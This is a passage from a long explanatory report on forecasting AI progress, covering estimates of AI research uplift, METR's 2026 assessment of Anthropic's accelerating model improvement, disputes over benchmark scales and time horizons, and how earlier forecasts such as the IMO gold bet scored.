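With no extra compute, an uplift of 4 makes research 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. Greenblatt estimated that the same uplift would speed up overall AI progress by about 1.75 times. The two figures are consistent if about two-thirds of progress comes from better methods, which faster research accelerates, and the rest comes from larger training runs, which continue at their old pace. Under the same assumption, an uplift of 1.6 gives an overall speed-up of 1.2, which is Todd's figure.

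Anthropic expected uplift to have a much smaller effect. In April it estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress would take an uplift of roughly 40, about ten times what its staff had reported. The table applies both sets of assumptions to other values.

| Researcher uplift | Overall speed-up on Anthropic's April assumptions | Overall speed-up on Greenblatt's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
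| 4 | 1.3 | 1.75 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Needed to double progress | 40 | about 5 |

Greenblatt and Anthropic disagree about how much compute limits research, and this matters as much as the disputed poll. An uplift of 12 would triple the pace of progress under Greenblatt's assumptions, but would fall well short of doubling it under Anthropic's.

### Turning uplift into a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, uses uplift to predict when AI will automate programming. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to code.

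The simple version of the method assumes that coding uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only the extra output due to AI. The waiting time is then

months = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

In summer 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2 and that the extra output (the uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months. To reach his target uplift of 20, the extra output has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing either estimate moves the date considerably.

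| Present coding uplift | Doubling time | Wait | Date, counting from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months | Autumn 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 months | Summer 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 months | Spring 2029 |

The doubling time comes mostly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months because colleagues he respected thought growth was slower. The surveys also asked different groups of people, and the 1.25 came from some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool. If employees exaggerate by the same proportion every time, the estimated growth is still roughly right, but a change in who answers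 can distort it.

The full model adds a feedback loop in which AI automates more coding tasks, research speeds up, models improve sooner, and the doubling time shrinks. The group also made separate forecasts from time horizons and from the leading company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. They gave coding uplift the most weight because its target is easier to define, while nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have.

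All three approaches gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the approaches are not fully independent, because the same people chose the inputs and similar expectations may have influenced each choice.

The group also compared events with *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in 2025, and found that progress was at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Kokotajlo made his forecast one month earlier than the model's because of this comparison. Lifland made his later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. Another member, Brendan, gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, compared with the model's 70% and nearly 90%. These forecasts all assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

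The model used 15 ECI points a year as the current rate of progress. That was reasonable for the industry's frontier that summer, but METR soon estimated a much faster rate for Anthropic.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased Anthropic models, but METR did not test them itself. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

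METR published its findings on 5 November. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

The main public evidence was a new fit to AECI scores.

| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
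| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier rate, making nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only errors in the models' scores, not choices such as which models to include and what distribution of task difficulty to assume. Most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 deserves more weight.

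METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, making the company's later progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, making its lead look too small. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also raises the concern that recent models may be overfitted to the tests, meaning that they have become better at those tests than at similar tasks.

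The unreleased models helped show whether Mythos Preview was a single jump or part of a lasting speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate of progress. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) The unreleased models did not fit that account, because their results kept moving further from the old trend. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

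A jump may still explain part of the rise. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR's main trend rises about 29 points a year, while this one would rise about 25. After a year they would differ by only 4 points, so it will be hard to tell which is right.

Later scores made it even less likely that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump with no lasting change in the rate of progress. If progress had returned to 15.5 points a year after Mythos Preview, the best model would have scored about 170 by November. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 179.4 and an unreleased model at 186.3. One reader replied that this was on trend, meaning the new, faster trend. Scores rose by roughly 30 points a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, although Anthropic may have adjusted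 the index in between.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the rate had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times its old level without AI's contribution. METR called the guess substantially uncertain and had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's role. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

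The interviews support both kinds of explanation. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress. AI could not yet carry out the most important parts of model training by itself, but staff described early signs that it might soon contribute more.

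In October's Slack polls, employees put their uplift at about 12. METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered quickly, with emoji. An uplift of 12 would have roughly tripled the rate of progress on Greenblatt's assumptions and raised it by about 60% on Anthropic's April assumptions. METR's estimate is between the two.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked in the other direction, asking how much uplift a doubling of overall progress would require. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If training runs keep growing at their old pace, better methods have to arrive about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widened this range to 2 to 3 because AI may have caused only part of the acceleration. If labour and compute matter equally in finding better methods, the required uplift is the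 square of this factor, or 4 to 9.

Cotra then raised the estimate to about 10 because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so uplift must keep growing just to hold the doubled rate steady. The result is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but this is weak confirmation because Cotra's estimate already assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration, and the polls are very rough.

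If uplift keeps growing quickly, progress could speed up much further. In Cotra's simplest extrapolation, superintelligence arrives within a year. For that to happen, researchers must keep finding improvements faster than the remaining ones get harder to find, even with their supply of compute growing no faster than before. METR studied such bottlenecks, but the details are in the material Anthropic removed.

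The report surprised several close followers of the subject. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, and thought the result meant that real progress was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. A few months earlier, its own authors had judged progress to be behind the scenario.

### What Anthropic redacted

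Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could tell readers when it did so and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

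Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, since rivals could use a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The public therefore has a benchmark fit that anyone can criticise, along with METR's word that stronger evidence exists. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have some reason to trust its judgement. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could put future access at risk. It also disclosed that one team member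 had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### One doubling for each company

The main rival explanation came from the writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist found that the industry's twofold speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI, which then had the most capable models for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such speed-up in 2024, but their rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025, a change visible in both Epoch AI's public scores and the AECI.

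On this reading, each company doubled its pace once, for the same reason. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning sped up OpenAI in 2024 and may have done the same for Anthropic a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, so they are not obviously needed to explain a similar one at Anthropic.

Todd's revenue figures show how a combined trend can mislead in this way, since a total can accelerate even if every company in it grows at a constant rate. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic made up more of the total, the combined growth rate rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annualised eightfold in early 2026.

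The lower estimate for all developers also fits this explanation, because if only Anthropic sped up in late 2025, adding other companies' models should shrink the effect.

One reply is that Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, in February 2025, about eight months before METR's breakpoint. The late arrival would therefore have to be a large increase in reasoning training rather than its first use. That is possible but harder to check from public releases.

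METR's account also allows for causes other than AI at the start. Cotra thinks a mixture of causes may have set off the acceleration, but that AI is now the main reason it continues. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that does not fully answer nostalgebraist's objection, because a company can give reinforcement learning a larger share of the same compute. METR saw how much compute Anthropic used for each kind of training, but the public cannot check whether those figures answer the objection.

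The two explanations predict different things.

| What to watch | If reasoning training reached Anthropic late | If AI is speeding up research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rate of progress | Stays near its pace since 2024 | Speeds up a second time |
| Anthropic's rate of progress | Slows once reasoning training becomes expensive to expand | Holds or keeps rising as models improve |
| Pretraining loss for a given amount of compute | Falls at about the old rate | Falls faster |

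OpenAI's rate is the clearest test, because the company has already had its doubling from reasoning models and has strong coding agents. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 about thirteen months later. That is 15 points a year, almost exactly the industry's pace since 2024. If OpenAI's rate had doubled for the whole period, Astra would have scored around 180. This shortfall is far larger than the scores' margin of error, so the evidence favours nostalgebraist's view.

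It does not rule out a more recent effect. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) cites OpenAI's report on research acceleration, according to which researchers' use of coding tools had grown by about 900% since July. Any resulting gains would barely have reached a model released in September. Grendel1209 still took the report as evidence against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's contributors were producing about eight times as much code, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. This would be expected if research had become limited by compute or by people's ability to choose and interpret experiments.

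Anthropic's recent public scores are evidence against nostalgebraist's argument, which depends on the industry's frontier having sped up only once. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 in June and Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November, or about 28 points a year. A year at that rate would mean that the frontier had sped up a second time. Two models over five months are too little to establish that, especially as Epoch AI changed its method between the two scores.

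Pretraining loss offers a more direct test. Pretraining, the initial training on text, comes before the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, so a late boost from reasoning training should not affect pretraining loss. But AI that speeds up research in general should lower it too. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss over time. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied with his company's curve (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Loss fell over time at both companies, but larger training runs also lower it. To isolate the effect of better research, forecasters need to know how much compute was used to train each model.

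The public evidence that Anthropic has accelerated is much stronger than the evidence for what caused it. The two explanations could both be partly right, with reasoning training starting the faster pace and AI help sustaining it.

### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

The cause also matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safety measures to what its models can do. The policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Cotra says has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up must plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to more compute or other inputs.

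Anthropic's statements changed quickly during 2026.

| Date | What Anthropic said about a doubling due to AI |
|---|---|
| April | "Well short of" it |
| August, public risk report | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August, private version | Central estimate just below 2, with more than 2 "plausible" |
| Early November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

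METR had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse answer options. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the level of risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More importantly, Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do the whole job. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the report.

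METR objected more sharply to the August report. Using numbers from the private version, it calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". A difference of 0.03 is trivial when the plausible range runs from below 1.5 to nearly 3, but the public wording suggested that Anthropic was clearly below the threshold.

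METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold should be crossed before the danger arrives.

By November, Cotra thought the threshold had clearly been crossed. METR's central estimates are slightly less conclusive. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level. Whether that meets the threshold depends on how much of the doubling has to come from AI.

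Kwa had pointed out another weakness in July, which is that the threshold doesn't count extra compute, even though it also speeds up progress. Under Greenblatt's formula, a researcher uplift of 3.5 and eight times the compute would make research about five times as productive, but the part due to AI would only just reach 2. A company could therefore be progressing much faster than the threshold indicates.

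On 10 November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because expecting a doubling is enough to meet the threshold. Anthropic could therefore accept that the threshold applied without confirming METR's estimate or settling how much of the acceleration had come from AI.

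## 2026: do the curves measure what forecasters need?

METR's public case that Anthropic had doubled its pace depended mainly on a line fitted to benchmark scores, as did the earlier finding that progress sped up in 2024. Critics of such lines objected that growth might soon flatten, that the vertical axis has no fixed unit, and that the tests leave out most kinds of work. By late 2026, there was enough new data to check parts of each objection.

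### A plateau predicted in February

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's time horizons fit a curve that levels off as well as one that keeps doubling. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted an S-curve to their 50% horizons:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, γ is the ceiling, and the other two constants set the curve's steepness and timing. In the fit, the turning point is 6 June 2025, after which horizons gain fewer minutes each month. METR had also tried an S-curve, but that curve's turning point was far in the future.

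A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, so the ceiling can be estimated from the inflection date. METR's time-horizon estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. If the curve was at about 105 minutes at its inflection point in June, its ceiling is about three and a half hours.

Ge and colleagues also gave a reason to expect a plateau. They split capability into two parts:

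horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base part covers what a model gains from its size, data and initial training. The reasoning part is zero for ordinary models. Each part follows its own S-curve over time. The fit put the base part's inflection point at 21 November 2024, ten weeks after the release of o1-preview, and the reasoning part's at 6 June 2026. The two parts multiply because reasoning training needs a strong model to start from. If a new technology starts improving quickly just as an older one levels off, their combined growth can look like a single steady exponential. On this account, exponential growth continues only while developers keep finding new technologies.

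They supported this with a proof for a simplified case, in which the product of several evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, slows as each curve turns, and levels off after the last one turns. Growth in this case can only slow down, so the proof does not explain why horizons grew faster from 2024. Growth in the fitted model can speed up because reasoning switches on partway through.

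The single S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues cautioned that the fits were not directly comparable. A larger problem is that they measured errors in minutes, which gives the newest models nearly all the weight. Putting GPT-4 at half a minute, when METR estimated 5.4 minutes, would add no more error than missing Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 3%. Forecasters can therefore learn little from the good fit about the first five years of the record.

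### Why an early S-curve cannot show its own ceiling

Scott Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, agrees that every exponential must flatten eventually but sees no reason for that to happen just when somebody fits a curve. Official forecasts repeatedly showed solar installations levelling off, but installations kept growing. United Nations forecasters made a similar mistake about falling birth rates. The airspeed record did flatten after three or four generations of engine, but an engineer could have used the limits of ramjets to predict roughly where. Alexander advises understanding the process behind a trend if possible, because the shape of the curve alone gives little warning of a slowdown.

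The algebra supports him, because an S-curve well below its ceiling is almost identical to an exponential. When the exponential reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the S-curve is only 9% below it. Even at the turning point, the S-curve is just 50% lower. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, so either gap would be hard to see in a single model. Many ceilings fit the same early data about equally well.

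For a forecaster who knows nothing about the process, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version he uses, if a trend has lasted T years,

chance that it ends within t more years = t / (T + t)

Counting from 2019 gives a T of about seven and a 2/9, or 22%, chance that the trend ends within two years. The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from the 2024 change of pace gives T = 2 and a 50% chance, but that is the chance of a change in either direction, including another speed-up.

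Newer models directly test the predicted ceiling. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figure for Opus 4.6. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figure for GPT-6 Astra, citing The Information.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Multiple of a 3.5-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last in the fit | November 2025 | 2.9 hours | 0.8 |
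| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12.2) | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | 3.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | At least 4.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | About 11, for a 40-hour week |

Opus 4.6 came out the same month as the paper, and even the bottom of its range is well above three and a half hours. METR changed its task suite during this period, but that cannot explain the difference, because Opus 4.5 had already scored 4.8 hours on the old suite.

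The two-part model takes longer to test because its second turning point is a year later. After that date, reasoning can at most double the horizon, and the base part should have little growth left. At METR's latest rate, one doubling takes less than four months, so under the model, the horizon should grow little after about October 2026. METR's November update found no break in the exponential trend, which is early evidence against this model too.

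The failed prediction does not show that growth will continue. Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said they mainly wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were. Their warning still holds, because METR's data contain no information about where the ceiling is. But it has no bearing on past jumps, such as the gains from reasoning models in 2024 and 2025, which would be just as large if progress stopped now.

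### An axis without a unit

Even a perfect forecast of METR's curve would not settle how much better the models had become. Opus 4.6's time horizon was nearly seven hours longer than Opus 4.5's, which in hours is more than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. The same gain is only 1.2 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. Both descriptions are correct, because capability has no natural unit for judging which gains are equal.

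The choice of scale matters most for claims of acceleration, because stretching parts of the axis can straighten any steadily rising record or put a bend in it. The usual answer is that the 2024 break is probably real because it appears in both the ECI and METR's time horizons. Critics reply that both could show it because of something they share.

They have a lot in common. Both use a logistic curve to turn success rates into distances and rely heavily on programming and other tasks that a computer can grade. Designers also write new tests with current models in mind.

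Suppose capability rose steadily, but many tests that came into use in 2024 had a cluster of questions slightly too hard for that year's models. A modest improvement would raise the scores on all of those tests at once. The ECI can correct for this by giving such tests a steep slope, but the correction works only if their curves are logistic. Without that assumption, the scores still give the order of the models but not the distances between them.

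Rankings are enough for some conclusions about jumps. OpenAI's o1 scored higher than GPT-4.5, a later non-reasoning model, and stretching the scale cannot reverse that order. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved far more contest problems with extended reasoning than without it. Both results show reasoning models gained something that non-reasoning models of the same period lacked.

The change of slope is harder to defend. Timing how long ordinary models and reasoning models each took to cross the same range of scores would avoid assuming that a point represents the same amount of capability anywhere on the scale. But the two groups hardly overlap on Epoch AI's trend lines. Ordinary models had reached 135.6 by February 2025, and reasoning models started at 137.3. The finding that the pace of progress roughly doubled therefore assumes that a point above 137 represents as much capability as a point below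 136. Nobody has shown that an artefact caused the 2024 break, but the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence against one than it appears.

### Are all of METR's doublings equal?

Researchers can test METR's scale more directly, because every task is labeled with the time it takes a human to complete. If the scale is even, each doubling of human time should make a task harder for AI by the same amount.

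This is roughly true over the whole suite. *BRIDGE* (2026) used only the models' results to estimate how hard METR's tasks were for AI. A straight line relating that difficulty to the logarithm of the time humans took accounted for 81% of the variation.

A close fit overall can hide an uneven stretch. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. In their main analysis,

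log-odds of success = ability − β × difficulty

difficulty = f(log of human time) + family effect + the task's own deviation

The family effect allows for groups of similar tasks that are all unusually easy or hard. METR's method in effect makes f a straight line, while Nguyen and Fithian let it curve and require only that tasks never get easier on average as they get longer.

They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and have the same height on METR's chart.

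To check that the bend was not just fitting noise, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their estimates did better than a straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new horizons fell outside METR's 95% ranges.

This finding might seem to explain the 2024 break, because a model crossing the flat stretch could add many minutes to its horizon with little gain in ability. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in February 2025, so the frontier crossed that stretch around the time of the break.

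But Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities without converting them to minutes, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons. By assuming a straight line, METR had smoothed over the flat stretch and produced something close to an ability score. The flat stretch is therefore unlikely to have caused the break in METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian dispute what a given step along the exponential curve means, but they do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

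They also found that repeated attempts add little information. Every attempt had the same result in 83% of model-task pairs, whereas about 60% would be expected if the attempts were independent. To measure a jump more precisely, METR needs more tasks rather than more tries at existing ones.

### Errors in the human times

METR's scale also depends on how long each task takes humans. These times often come from a handful of people, leave out those who failed, or are experts' guesses, but METR treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried these uncertainties through to the final estimates.

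| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Allow for uncertainty in the human times | Ranges for the horizons widen by 14% |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Shift all human times by the typical difference between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Any of the variations tried | Doubling times change by less than 10% |

The doubling time is stable because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without tilting it. The error still affects forecasts of when AI will reach a given level. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by about three and a half months at METR's January estimate of 89 days per doubling.

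An error in METR's task times that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR caused such an error by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people. If ordinary professionals would have needed twice as long as METR recorded on eight-hour tasks, but the same time on four-minute ones, the rise from a 4-minute horizon to one recorded as 8 hours would be 7.9 doublings instead of 6.9. The true doubling time would then be about 13% shorter. METR's data on who attempted which task could show whether this happened.

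The choice of tasks has already made a larger difference than anything in the table. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that had time horizons on both versions of METR's suite. For each time the horizon doubled between two models on the old suite, it doubled about 1.2 times on the new one. That difference alone would shorten a doubling time of 109 days to 90, and METR's revision shortened it to 89. A forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting would see an acceleration that came entirely from the change in tasks.

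The marking software had a smaller effect. When METR ran the old tasks on a new system, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. For both models, the old and new ranges overlapped.

### How few sources the forecasts depend on

Independent measurements would help show whether a break is an artefact, but Costa found few. His audit covered 62 AI systems, 27 closed and 35 open, with a cutoff of 12 August 2026. Only seven, all closed, had both a METR horizon and a public estimate of training compute, which leaves seven data points for forecasting time horizons from compute. Nineteen of the closed models had no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. All the open models had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon.

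METR also supplied 52 of the 71 main quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. A flaw in METR's tasks or marking could affect all 52, so they are not independent confirmations of a trend. Costa chose the systems partly for a study of compute and capability, so 73% is not METR's share of all AI measurement, but it does show how much of this kind of forecast depends on one organisation.

Six models in the audit had scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The gaps between the models were almost the same size on both tests when measured in log-odds. On MMLU-Pro, they were about 30% larger in percentage points and twice as large on a logarithmic scale. With six shared models, a comparison like this can reliably detect only differences of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference between the two METR suites would take about 31 shared models.

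Costa argues that a forecast should name the version of the test, the scale and the source it relies on. For claims about jumps, that means running old and new models on the same tasks. The long-run exponential growth that METR reports holds up under all these checks, but a claim that its pace has changed by 10% or 20% holds up only if the tasks stayed the same.

### METR's second task suite

By early 2026, METR's suite was nearly saturated. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results on more open-ended tasks and on tasks that should take people far longer than any in the original set. GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that would take a person about a working week. Faisal reports that the length of tasks frontier models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

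That is about 110 days, between METR's January figures of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 for models since 2024. It is not good evidence of either a slowdown or a second acceleration, especially as the tasks changed again. The longest human completion times are also estimates, and Nguyen and Fithian warned in October that difficulty might rise unusually slowly or steeply on longer tasks.

The open-ended tasks address a more basic question: how far progress on verifiable tasks (those whose results a computer can check) extends to other work. For example, reinforcement learning is hard to use for choosing a research direction because the result may take months to become clear.

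METR included two kinds of judgement task relevant to AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, adds that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

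According to the same summary, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems inconsistent with the finding that none of the designs was useful, but perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard without being one a researcher would choose to run. Models improved over the year, but two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a rate or identify a jump. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

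Other organisations found a similar gap. That same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

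These results measure AI's level of ability, not its rate of improvement. AI might be a year or two behind on judgement but improving at the same rate, or it might be improving more slowly. A forecaster would need several years of scores on the same open-ended tasks to tell which.

Time horizons may not be the right scale for forecasters. They work only when the time a task takes a person is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier research that found a weak relationship between the two in video understanding and in a broad range of economically useful tasks. A person might need ten minutes to choose a research question and a week to write the code for it, but choosing the question could be harder for AI.

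The gap also matters for the argument that AI is speeding up its own development. Cotra says doubling Anthropic's progress would take an uplift comparable to researchers thinking, reading and typing ten times as fast. That uplift is harder to achieve if AI helps much less with deciding what to test. However, METR's November results covered public models, and Anthropic's researchers also use stronger internal ones.

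The evidence of acceleration so far comes from verifiable work, mostly programming and mathematics, as Epoch AI had cautioned. It holds up well for that work, and the measurements now extend to tasks that take about a week. Nobody has yet shown whether judgement has accelerated similarly.

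## 2025 and 2026: how the forecasts scored

By late 2026, enough dated predictions had resolved to compare different kinds of forecaster on the same events. Superforecasters, AI experts, safety researchers and heads of AI companies had all made predictions about benchmarks, revenue or mathematics. Most had expected less than happened, but they also overestimated several things.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

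The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives the world's best school-age mathematicians six problems in two 4.5-hour exams. Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet on whether an AI would be able to win gold at the IMO in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance at under 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at over 16%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how superforecasters and experts answered a similar question in a 2022 tournament.

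In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025).

One way to score a forecast is by how surprising it made the outcome:

surprise in bits = −log₂(probability given to what happened)

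Each extra bit means the forecaster gave the outcome half as much probability.

| Forecaster | Chance given to gold by 2025 | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 bits |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |

Yudkowsky beat Christiano by one bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have won by only about an eighth of a bit, because both thought gold unlikely. Christiano said it would be reasonable not to update much on the result, since neither had thought about the question very carefully. Some less prominent forecasters did better. One reader of the post gave 30%, and another bet against gold on a new Manifold market, moving its probability from 58% to 40%, and still thought that was too high.

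Christiano had also written down how a gold medal would change his other forecasts. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He planned a smaller change if the AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, as happened in 2025, when neither company's model solved problem 6.

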